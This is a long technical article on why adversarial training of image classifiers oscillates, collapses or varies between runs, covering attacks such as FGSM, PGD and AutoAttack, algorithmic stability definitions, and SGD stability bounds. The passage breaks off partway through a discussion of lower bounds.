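# The stability of adversarial training: why it oscillates, collapses and varies between runs

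## Adversarial training and three ways it can be unstable

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, harder to fool. At each training step, an attack algorithm slightly alters the inputs to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, describes adversarial training as the most widely studied family of defences.

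Adversarial training is also less dependable than ordinary training. The finished model can depend strongly on individual training images, its robustness can rise and then fall within a single run, and two runs of the same code can produce very different results. Researchers call all three "instability", which can be confusing because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Adversarial examples and the objective

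An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built such inputs for classifiers of handwritten digits. They changed each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong.

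Their explanation is that small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results into a score. Suppose an attacker shifts all *n* values by ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. The score then moves by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The change in score therefore grows with the number of values, while each value moves by only ε. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

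The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers usually set it to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by at most eight levels, which should leave the picture's true label the same.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the mathematical form that most later work uses. For a training set of *n* examples it is

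$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an image and its correct label, and $\delta_i$ is a change to that image that alters no pixel by more than ε. The loss *L* is a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Attacking the model means looking for the inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss on one example. Training the model means looking for the weights that achieve the outer minimum. If the worst-case loss were small for every input, no change within the limit ε could fool the model. That guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can compute in practice for deep networks.

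### One step of training

Ordinary training uses gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight slightly against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every move would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

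*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) is a controlled comparison of more than twenty training methods. It used typical settings: SGD with batches of 128 images, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and 100 epochs. The CIFAR-10 runs trained on 49,000 images, or about 383 updates per epoch.

Adversarial training inserts an attack into each of these updates:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image, using the weights as they stand at that moment.
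3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights against it.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, write the step for a single example as

$$x^{\text{adv}}_t=\pi(x;\,y,\,\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\tau_t\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\,x^{\text{adv}}_t,\,y)$$

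where π is the attack and $\tau_t$ the learning rate (the symbol for the weights is changed here to θ). The altered image depends on the weights, but the gradient in the second equation ignores that dependence.

A change in the weights would also change the attack's output, but Mądry and colleagues justify ignoring this dependence with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. The theorem implies that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They also point out that deep networks break both conditions, because common network components have kinks and the attack only approximates the maximum. Their case for the shortcut therefore rests on their experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. This shows progress on the training set but is much weaker evidence of robustness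 on new images.

The loop also differs from ordinary training in that the images change along with the weights. After each update, the next attack generates new images using the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as continually updating the supply of adversarial examples. They also noticed that gradient descent cannot account for how an update will change the images their attack produces, because the attack uses only the signs of slopes and the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere.

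### Two attacks, and why they fall short of the maximum

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, this time with the weights fixed, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible change. With weights of 2 and −1, an input of the positive class and ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first input value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. This cuts the score by 0.3, the most the budget allows. A deep network is not linear, so the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget.

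Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels, starting from a random point within the budget. Seven steps could move a pixel fourteen levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget.

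PGD still finds only an approximate maximum. As a function of the image, the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs from one starting point ends near one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height. This suggests that an attack that misses the highest peak usually still reaches a loss almost as high, though a much higher peak that gradient steps rarely reach could still exist. The number of steps also matters. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

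Each extra step makes training slower because it requires another gradient computation. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 comparison, training took about 7,000 seconds with PGD and about 2,000 with plain FGSM. This time saving is why researchers remain interested in single-step training even though it tends to fail suddenly.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, notes that computing this share exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead report accuracy under a stated attack. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find changes that cause more errors.

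The gap can be large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to two causes. One is its fixed step size, which can leave the attack well below the highest loss. The other is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant has the same effect, so the model looks robust even though its decisions have not changed.

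Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which does not change when the class scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the suite to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. A model from Mądry's group fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and another defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

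AutoAttack has since become the accepted test, though it too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and rerunning Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's recent comparison reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

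The measured instability also depends on which attack is used to test the models. Pan and Yao trained models three times with each method, using a different seed each time. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. For a single-step method called ELLE, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the same models averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points.

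### Three kinds of instability

One kind of instability is sensitivity to a single training example. It can be measured by training two models on datasets that differ in only one image. The procedure is unstable in this sense if replacing one image among 50,000 can noticeably change the loss on some input.

Robust accuracy can change over training time within a single run. It may swing up and down between epochs, decline slowly after a peak (robust overfitting) or collapse to near zero during single-step training (catastrophic overfitting). For example, Tian and Mao trained a model on CIFAR-10 with three-step PGD, and its error on attacked test images began to rise after they cut the learning rate at epoch 100.

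Difference between seeds means that repeated runs on the same data give different results. The differences can be small. When Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier with five seeds, four of the runs had an error of 0.77% on unaltered test images and the fifth had 0.83%.

The following invented figures show robust accuracy, in per cent, for two training procedures, each run with two seeds.

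| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A, seed 1 | 38 | 47 | 35 | 48 | 36 |
| Procedure A, seed 2 | 37 | 47 | 36 | 48 | 35 |
| Procedure B, seed 1 | 30 | 38 | 43 | 46 | 47 |
| Procedure B, seed 2 | 21 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 32 |

Procedure A swings by about twelve points from epoch to epoch, but its two seeds give nearly identical results. Procedure B improves smoothly in both runs, but the runs end fifteen points apart. These results don't measure sensitivity to a single training example, because all four runs use the same data. Measuring that would require replacing an image and training again.

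The terms in use don't make these differences clear. Pan and Yao, for example, use "training stability" to mean the spread between seeds. They also keep the version of the model from each run that does best on held-out images. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it would probably give procedure A a score of 48% with both seeds, making it look perfectly stable.

In learning theory, "algorithmic stability" refers only to sensitivity to a change in one training example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, define it by how much the expected loss changes between two training sets that differ in one example, and they average over the algorithm's random choices before comparing. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) also defines it by the effect of changing one sample.

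A training procedure can have perfect algorithmic stability and still be unstable in either of the other two senses. For example, a procedure could ignore its training data and switch between two fixed sets of weights, one good and one bad, at every epoch. Replacing a training example changes nothing, so its algorithmic stability is perfect, but its robustness oscillates forever. Another procedure could toss a coin at the start to pick one of the two sets for the whole run. Different seeds give very different models, but the average over coin tosses is the same for every training set, so algorithmic stability is again perfect.

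Conversely, a method can have low algorithmic stability without oscillating or varying between runs. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. Replacing one stored image can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but the classifier has no epochs to oscillate over and needs no seed. Xing, Song and Cheng argue in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* that adversarial training has worse algorithmic stability than ordinary training because its loss is not differentiable everywhere. Their argument concerns replaced training examples, so a claim that robustness swings between epochs needs separate evidence.

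## How stability is defined and measured

Statisticians have studied how strongly a learning algorithm depends on individual training examples since the 1970s, and have exact definitions of this dependence. Researchers mostly measure swings between epochs and differences between seeds with simple summaries of accuracy curves.

### Uniform stability

Most later work starts from the definition in *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002), which compares a model trained on *n* examples with a model trained on the same examples minus one. The training algorithm has uniform stability γ if the two models' losses on any input differ by at most γ, whatever the training set and the removed example. Replacing an example is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2γ. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when γ shrinks in proportion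 to 1/*n*.

Their definition covers only algorithms without random choices. SGD makes many, so Hardt and colleagues adapted it. Let ℓ(θ; *z*) be the loss of weights θ on an example *z*, and let *A*(*S*) be the weights that algorithm *A* produces from the training set *S*. The algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if, for all training sets *S* and *S′* that differ in one example,

$$\sup_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)\big]\le\gamma$$

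The symbol sup stands for the worst case over inputs, and the expectation averages over the algorithm's random draws.

### Why stability limits the generalization gap

The generalization gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Uniform stability matters to learning theorists because it guarantees that the expected gap is at most γ, which can be proved in a few lines.

A training set $S = (z_1, …, z_n)$ and one extra example $z'$ are drawn from the same source. The set $S^{(i)}$ is $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$.

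1. The model *A*(*S*) has never met $z'$, so its average loss on $z'$ is its expected loss on new data.
2. The model $A(S^{(i)})$ did train on $z'$. Since $z'$ and $z_i$ come from the same source, its average loss on $z'$ equals the average loss of *A*(*S*) on its own training example $z_i$.
3. The expected gap is therefore the average over *i* of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S);z')-\ell(A(S^{(i)});z')\big]$$

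Each of these terms compares two models on the same input, and the models' training sets differ in one example. Uniform stability caps each term at γ, so the average is also at most γ.

An algorithm that ignores its data has no expected gap, but its loss may be high on both old and new data, so the theorem doesn't show whether a model is good. A large γ allows a large gap but doesn't prove that there is one, because the input with the worst change in loss may rarely occur.

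The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. In adversarial training, one can replace ℓ with the worst-case loss, and the same steps then bound the gap between robust loss on new data and on training data. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) starts from this kind of result. Using the worst-case loss does change how hard it is to show that γ is small.

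### Argument stability

The usual way to bound γ is to compare the weights of the two models instead of their losses. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, named this argument stability, because the weights are the argument of the loss function. In the version that Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, use for randomised algorithms, it is the largest value over all *S* and *S′* of

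$$\mathbb{E}_A\,\|A(S)-A(S')\|$$

where the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance.

If the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is never steeper than *L*, then two sets of weights a distance *d* apart have losses that differ by at most *Ld*. Argument stability of *d* therefore implies uniform stability of at most *Ld*. Uniform stability does not imply argument stability, as Liu and colleagues point out. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not any of the predictions.

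### Following two runs of SGD

Hardt and colleagues used this route to show that SGD is stable. Their simplest result requires each example's loss, as a function of the weights, to meet three conditions. The slope of the loss must never exceed *L*. The loss must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that in one dimension its slope never decreases from left to right. It must also be β-smooth, which means that its slopes at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between them.

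SGD is run twice, once on *S* and once on *S′*, from the same initial weights and with the same random draws, so at each step both runs pick the example at the same position in their lists. Any difference between the runs comes from the one position where the lists differ.

Suppose first that both runs pick a shared example. In one dimension, the slope is at least as large for the run further to the right, so that run moves at least as far to the left (or no further to the right) as the other. This can't widen the gap between them unless they overshoot and swap places. Their slopes differ by at most β times the gap, so with learning rate α they move relative to each other by at most αβ times the gap. If α is at most 2/β, this is at most twice the gap, so even if they swap places they end up no further apart than before. The same holds in any number of dimensions.

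With probability 1/*n*, the runs instead pick the differing example. Each run then moves by at most α*L*, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance between them grows by at most 2α*L*.

Write $\delta_t$ for the distance after *t* steps. Putting the two cases together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}]\le\mathbb{E}[\delta_t]+\frac{2\alpha L}{n},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta_T]\le\frac{2L\alpha T}{n}$$

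because both runs start at distance zero. Multiplying by *L* once more turns this into a bound of 2*L*²α*T*/*n* on uniform stability, and therefore on the expected gap.

With *L* = 1, α = 0.01, *n* = 50,000 and *T* = 1,000,000 single-example updates, the runs use the differing example 20 times on average. Each use adds at most 0.02 to the distance between them, so the expected distance is at most 0.4. Because *L* = 1, the expected gap is also at most 0.4. For comparison, a ten-class model that gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3.

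The ratio *T*/*n* is the number of epochs, so more data improves this bound only if the number of updates grows more slowly than the dataset or the learning rate shrinks. Doubling the dataset while still training for 20 epochs at the same learning rate leaves the bound at 0.4.

### Where the argument stops working

The argument depends mostly on the first case, which fails for losses with sharp corners, as Bassily and colleagues stress. For example, the loss |*w*| is convex but has a corner at zero. Suppose two runs are at *w* = 0.001 and *w* = −0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on a shared example moves the first to −0.009 and the second to 0.009, increasing the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.018. The worst-case loss in adversarial training can have such corners even when the ordinary loss has none.

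Deep networks also have non-convex losses, so a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + αβ. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, a thousand such steps could multiply it by about 21,000. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by requiring a learning rate that falls at least as fast as *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. They also use the fact that the two runs stay identical until the differing example first comes up, by which time the steps have usually become small. Their bound then grows like $T^{1-1/(\beta c+1)}/n$, which is slightly slower than linear in the number of steps *T*. Few people train networks with a learning rate that falls this fast.

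*Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) analyses how rounding affects SGD when weights can take only evenly spaced values. With a single weight, a bound proportional to *T*/*n* still holds. With more than one, rounding can push the two runs apart on shared examples even when the loss is convex and smooth. The paper proves this with a constructed example, which doesn't show how often it happens. The 2016 argument also doesn't cover momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses that case.

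### Averages in place of the worst case

Uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that this makes it too pessimistic, since it must hold even for the worst possible data and starting point. They use on-average stability, which averages over training sets and replacement examples drawn from the actual data distribution. The idea comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* defines an intermediate notion, data-dependent uniform stability.

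| Notion | Training set | Replacement example | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Worst case | Worst case | Losses on the worst input |
| Argument | Worst case | Worst case | Weights |
| Data-dependent uniform | Average | Worst case | Losses on the worst input |
| On-average | Average | Average | Losses on the replacement example |

On-average stability, the last entry in the table, measures the loss on the example that one model trained on and the other didn't. This is the quantity in step 3 of the proof above. A lemma of Bousquet and Elisseeff shows that if the order of the training examples makes no difference on average, on-average stability equals the expected gap rather than only bounding it.

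A classifier's measured stability can depend heavily on which inputs it is tested on, as a nearest-neighbour classifier shows. Replacing one of 50,000 stored images changes the nearest neighbour of a fresh image with a probability of at most about 2 in 50,000, on average, so the classifier is extremely stable on fresh images. It is not stable on the replaced image itself, which it always labels correctly when the image is stored but may well get wrong when it isn't. Because the classifier makes no errors on stored images, its generalisation gap equals its error on new images.

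Averaging makes room for facts about the data and the starting point. For convex smooth losses, one pass through the data and a learning rate of *c*/√*t*, Kuzborskij and Lampert prove on-average stability of order

$$\sqrt{c\,(R_1-R^*)}\;\frac{T^{1/4}}{n}+c\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{n}$$

where $R_1$ is the expected loss at the initial weights, $R^*$ is the lowest achievable expected loss and σ measures how noisy the gradients are. A run that starts near the optimum has little reason to move, so one example can do little to it. If the gradients are very noisy, the second term dominates and the advantage disappears. For non-convex losses their bound also depends on the curvature at the starting point, with flatter starts giving better stability. No bound on uniform stability could depend on the start in this way, because it has to cover the worst one.

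Stability can also be defined as the average change in the weights when each training example is replaced in turn, which *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls on-average model stability. One version of this measure bounds the gap without assuming any limit *L* on the slope.

### Why nobody can measure the worst case

Uniform stability, γ, is the largest change in loss over all datasets, all replacements of one training example and all inputs. An experiment can try only a few replacements. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a single replacement can be any of 256 to the power 3,072 images, a number with about 7,400 digits. If one replacement changes the loss by 0.7, then γ is at least 0.7, but γ could still be large even if none of the replacements tried changes the loss much.

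Using an average doesn't fully solve the problem. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) studies tests that can run a training algorithm any number of times but can't inspect its inner workings. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend this work to tests with limited computation. They call an algorithm stable if removing one training example rarely changes the prediction on a new input by more than a set tolerance. A valid test must rarely declare an unstable algorithm stable, whatever the algorithm or data source.

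Their theorem limits what a test can establish with a dataset like CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 labelled images. Suppose "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, the training sets have 50,000 images, and the test may wrongly certify an unstable algorithm at most 5% of the time. Then no valid test can certify even a perfectly stable algorithm more than about 5.3% of the time, which is barely better than certifying at random 5% of the time. This is because 60,000 images supply only one independent training set of the required size. Resampling them allows more training runs but adds no evidence about uncollected images.

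These limits apply to tests that assume nothing, whereas a proof can use what is known about the algorithm, as the argument for SGD does. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* falls between the two. It fixes the observed dataset and computes, during training, a region that must contain the weights if any single training example is replaced. A further inequality extends the result to other datasets from the same source. The paper's largest tests are on image benchmarks and the training of classification heads on large language models. Another approach is to make the algorithm stable by design, for instance by combining many models. Barber (2026) develops a general framework for doing so in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*.

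### Practical gauges

The closest experimental counterpart of argument stability is the distance between twin runs, which train on datasets that differ in one example. Hardt and colleagues removed a random example from the training set, then made a second dataset by replacing one of the remaining examples with it. They trained a network on each dataset with the same seed and recorded the distance between the two networks' weights in each layer after every 100 updates. The distance grew less than linearly with the number of updates, even where their theory allowed exponential growth. It also tended to rise and fall with the generalization gap. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it grew much less when the swapped example came up late in each epoch than when it came up early.

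A twin-run experiment tests an ordinary swap in the training data, so it gives little information about the worst possible swap. A large distance between the twins' weights can also be harmless, since different weights may give the same predictions. In adversarial training, the twins must share the random starting points of the attacks as well as the order of the images. Even then, parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can grow. Training a control pair on identical data shows how much of the distance comes from rounding.

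The weight change between successive steps, $\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|$, can be measured from a single run. For plain SGD it equals the learning rate times the gradient norm, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduces it tenfold, whether or not training has settled. Small changes don't rule out oscillation, because a run can move around a large cycle indefinitely in small steps. The measure can also miss a collapse, because a modest change in the weights can greatly reduce robustness.

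A third measure of stability is the best robust accuracy reached during a run minus the final robust accuracy. If a run peaks at 52% and ends at 44%, the loss is eight points. This figure doesn't distinguish between a slow decline, a sudden drop near the end and a swing that happened to be at its low point when training stopped. A run that never became robust also scores close to zero, so it appears stable. The highest of 100 noisy measurements is probably too high, so the best epoch should be chosen on one set of images and scored on another.

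Differences between runs are commonly measured by the standard deviation over seeds, but very different patterns can give nearly the same value. Runs with robust accuracies of 47%, 47% and 3% have a mean of 32.3% and a standard deviation of 25.4 points. Runs at 7%, 33% and 58% have a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 25.5 points. The first method usually works but sometimes fails completely, while the second is unpredictable throughout. Pan and Yao link the large spread of ELLE to both catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the initial weights, which the standard deviation alone can't distinguish.

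Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If accuracies followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the measured value to more than six times it. Rare collapses make the estimate even worse, because three runs can easily miss them.

The share of runs that collapse is a direct measure of this failure. It requires a threshold for collapse, such as robust accuracy below 5% under a stated attack, and a stated length of training, since a run that has not collapsed by epoch 30 may collapse by epoch 60. It does not measure variation among the runs that don't collapse. It also takes many runs to estimate well. If none of three runs collapses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true collapse rate is about 63%. With no collapses in 20 runs, the limit is about 14%.

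### How averaging can hide a cycle

Gradient descent on the loss *w*²/2 with a learning rate of 2 shows how an average can mislead. This loss has β = 1, so 2 is the largest learning rate for which the convex argument holds. The slope at *w* is *w*, so each update takes *w* to *w* − 2*w* = −*w*. A weight that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Two runs from different nonzero starting points therefore stay the same distance apart, although neither settles.

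Suppose a model alternates between two sets of weights from one epoch to the next, with a robust accuracy of 50% at one and 30% at the other. The average over any even number of successive epochs is 40%, so a curve smoothed this way is flat. Measuring only every second epoch also gives a flat curve, at either 50% or 30%. The difference between best and final accuracy is either zero or 20 points, depending on which set of weights training ends with.

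Averaging over seeds can have the same effect. If half the runs are at 50% while the other half are at 30%, their mean stays at 40% in every epoch.

Averaging the weights is different from averaging the accuracies. In the example with *w*²/2, the weights 1 and −1 average to 0, which minimizes the loss but which the run never reaches. The averaged model may be better or worse than both of the models it came from, so its robustness has to be tested separately. Detecting the cycle requires measuring robust accuracy at every epoch and averaging the size of the change from each epoch to the next, which here is twenty points.

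## Why training on the worst case weakens stability

Training on the worst case can create sharp corners in the loss, where the stability argument of Hardt and colleagues fails. Several groups have proved bounds on how much this reduces stability, and their bounds differ widely.

### How smooth curves make a kink

A model with a single weight *w* is enough to produce a kink. Suppose the model predicts *wx* from an input *x*, the loss is the squared error, and a training example has *x* = 1 and a correct answer of 1. An attacker may shift *x* by up to 0.1. Whatever the weight, the loss is highest at one end of the allowed range, so the worst-case loss is

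$$h(w)=\max\big\{(0.9w-1)^2,\;(1.1w-1)^2\big\}$$

Each of the two terms is a smooth parabola in *w*. The parabolas cross at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, and the worst-case loss is the higher of the two at each *w*. The attacker's best input is 0.9 between the crossings and 1.1 elsewhere. At *w* = 1 the two pieces meet in a V with slightly curved sides, and the slope jumps by 0.4, from −0.18 just to the left to 0.22 just to the right. At *w* = 0 the slope also jumps by 0.4, from −2.2 to −1.8, but this looks like only a faint bend because the loss falls steeply on both sides.

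Suppose two runs are at *w* = 0.999 and *w* = 1.001, with a learning rate of 0.1. One step of ordinary training, with *x* = 1, brings them slightly closer, from 0.002 apart to 0.0016. In adversarial training, the two runs face different attacks, so they step past each other in opposite directions and end up 0.038 apart, about nineteen times as far as before. They also tend to stay in this area, because the worst-case loss is lowest at the kink itself.

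These two crossings match the two sources of kinks that Xing and colleagues identify. The first is weights near zero, which in linear regression cause a kink regardless of the data. The second is an exact fit to a training example. The loss on that example is then nearly flat as a function of the input, so no attack direction is clearly best, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse the attack. The second source is harder to avoid because training aims to fit the examples.

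Deep networks probably have many more kinks. Mądry's group found that the loss around a single image has many separate peaks of very similar height. A small change in the weights could easily change which peak is highest, making the best attack jump from one to another. Their experiment held the weights fixed, so it makes such jumps plausible but doesn't show how often they happen.

The kinks would disappear if the loss, as a function of the image, had one peak and curved downwards everywhere at some minimum rate. The best attack would then move gradually as the weights changed, and the ordinary stability bound would apply. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* that real networks don't have this property.

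### A bound for any convex loss

Bassily and colleagues worked out how far two runs can separate when the loss is convex but may have kinks anywhere. As before, *L* is the steepest slope of the loss, α the learning rate, *T* the number of steps and *n* the number of training examples.

Consider a step on a shared example. Neither run's gradient is longer than *L*, so the two gradients differ by at most 2*L*, and the runs move relative to each other by at most 2α*L*. Convexity limits the direction of this movement. It can point towards closing the gap or at right angles to it, but never directly towards widening it. In the worst case it is at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

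$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2+4\alpha^2L^2$$

where $\delta_t$ is the distance after *t* steps. After *T* such steps the distance is at most 2*L*α√*T*. The steps on the differing example add a little more, and the total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_T]\le 2L\alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{4L\alpha T}{n}$$

With the same values as before (*L* = 1, α = 0.01, *n* = 50,000 and *T* = 1,000,000), this bound is 20.8, compared with 0.4 for smooth losses. The first term contributes 20 of the 20.8, so almost all of the possible separation arises on examples that the two runs have in common. That term doesn't contain *n*, so a larger training set doesn't reduce it.

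Bassily and colleagues also show that separation of this order can happen. Their construction takes the maximum of many linear functions and adds a slight slope that only the differing training example supplies. The run starts where the linear functions meet. The slope moves it off that point, after which each step is at right angles to its current position, and the distance grows like α√*T*. The construction needs about 1/α² weights, or 10,000 at this learning rate, which any modern network has. Averaging the weights along the run doesn't remove the effect.

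With a much smaller learning rate, of order $n^{-3/2}$, and *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of training examples, both the training error and the stability bound become small. For 50,000 images, that means 2.5 billion single-example steps, or 50,000 epochs, at a learning rate of around one ten-millionth. Xing and colleagues call this choice impractical.

### Applying it to adversarial training

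If the ordinary loss is convex in the weights for every input, the worst-case loss is convex too, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Xing and colleagues could therefore apply the upper bound directly to adversarial training. The lower bound needed more work because Bassily and colleagues had designed their own loss with kinks, and the kinks that an attack creates might have been milder.

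Xing and colleagues constructed a differentiable convex loss and a perturbation budget for which adversarial training separates two runs by an amount of order

$$\min\{1,\,T/n\}\;\alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{\alpha T}{n}$$

Ordinary training on a smooth convex loss has only the second term, so the attack alone can add the √*T* term. This is an existence result for one constructed loss, and it gives no estimate for a particular network.

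Xiao and colleagues object that the upper bound does not contain the perturbation budget, ε. As ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training turns into ordinary training, so a useful bound should fall to 0.4 in the example above. This one stays at 20.8 whatever the budget, so it can't explain why the gap between training and test performance widens as the attack gets stronger.

### Jumps of limited size

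Their reply is to measure how large the jumps can be. They call a loss *h* η-approximately β-smooth if, for any two sets of weights,

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\|\le\beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+\eta$$

When η = 0, this condition is ordinary smoothness. A positive η lets the gradient jump by up to η between weights that are arbitrarily close. Since no gradient is longer than *L*, no jump can exceed 2*L*, so the condition adds no further restriction once η reaches 2*L*.

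The worst-case loss meets this condition if the gradient of the ordinary loss changes at a rate of at most β with the weights and at most $L_z$ with the input. To prove this, let $x_1$ be the worst input for weights $\theta_1$, and $x_2$ the worst input for $\theta_2$.

1. Change the weights from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ but keep the input $x_1$. The gradient changes by at most β times the distance between the weights.
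2. Keep the weights $\theta_2$ and change the input from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Both inputs lie within ε of the original image, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the gradient changes by at most $2L_z\varepsilon$.

Together these give the definition with $\eta=2L_z\varepsilon$. In the one-weight model at *w* = 1, the gradient changes by an average of 2 per unit of input as *x* goes from 0.9 to 1.1, so the formula gives 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, which equals the jump in slope.

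Xiao and colleagues then follow two runs as in the smooth case. For a convex loss and a learning rate of at most 1/β, a step on a shared example can add at most αη to the distance between them. The differing example contributes as much as before. Adding up *T* steps and multiplying by *L* gives a bound on the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap}\le L\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\alpha T$$

When ε is zero, so is η, and the bound is the ordinary 0.4. With η = 0.001, one two-thousandth of the largest possible jump, the bound rises to 10.4. The added 10 doesn't depend directly on *n*, but if training lasts a fixed number of epochs, it grows with the dataset because *T* does. At 20 epochs, 100,000 images would add 20 instead of 10. Tian and Mao criticize the bound for not vanishing as the sample grows. An upper bound that rises with more data can't explain why more data helps, even though it can still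 be true.

### Closing the gap between the bounds

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the runs, of order

$$\eta\alpha\sqrt{T}+\frac{L\alpha T}{n}$$

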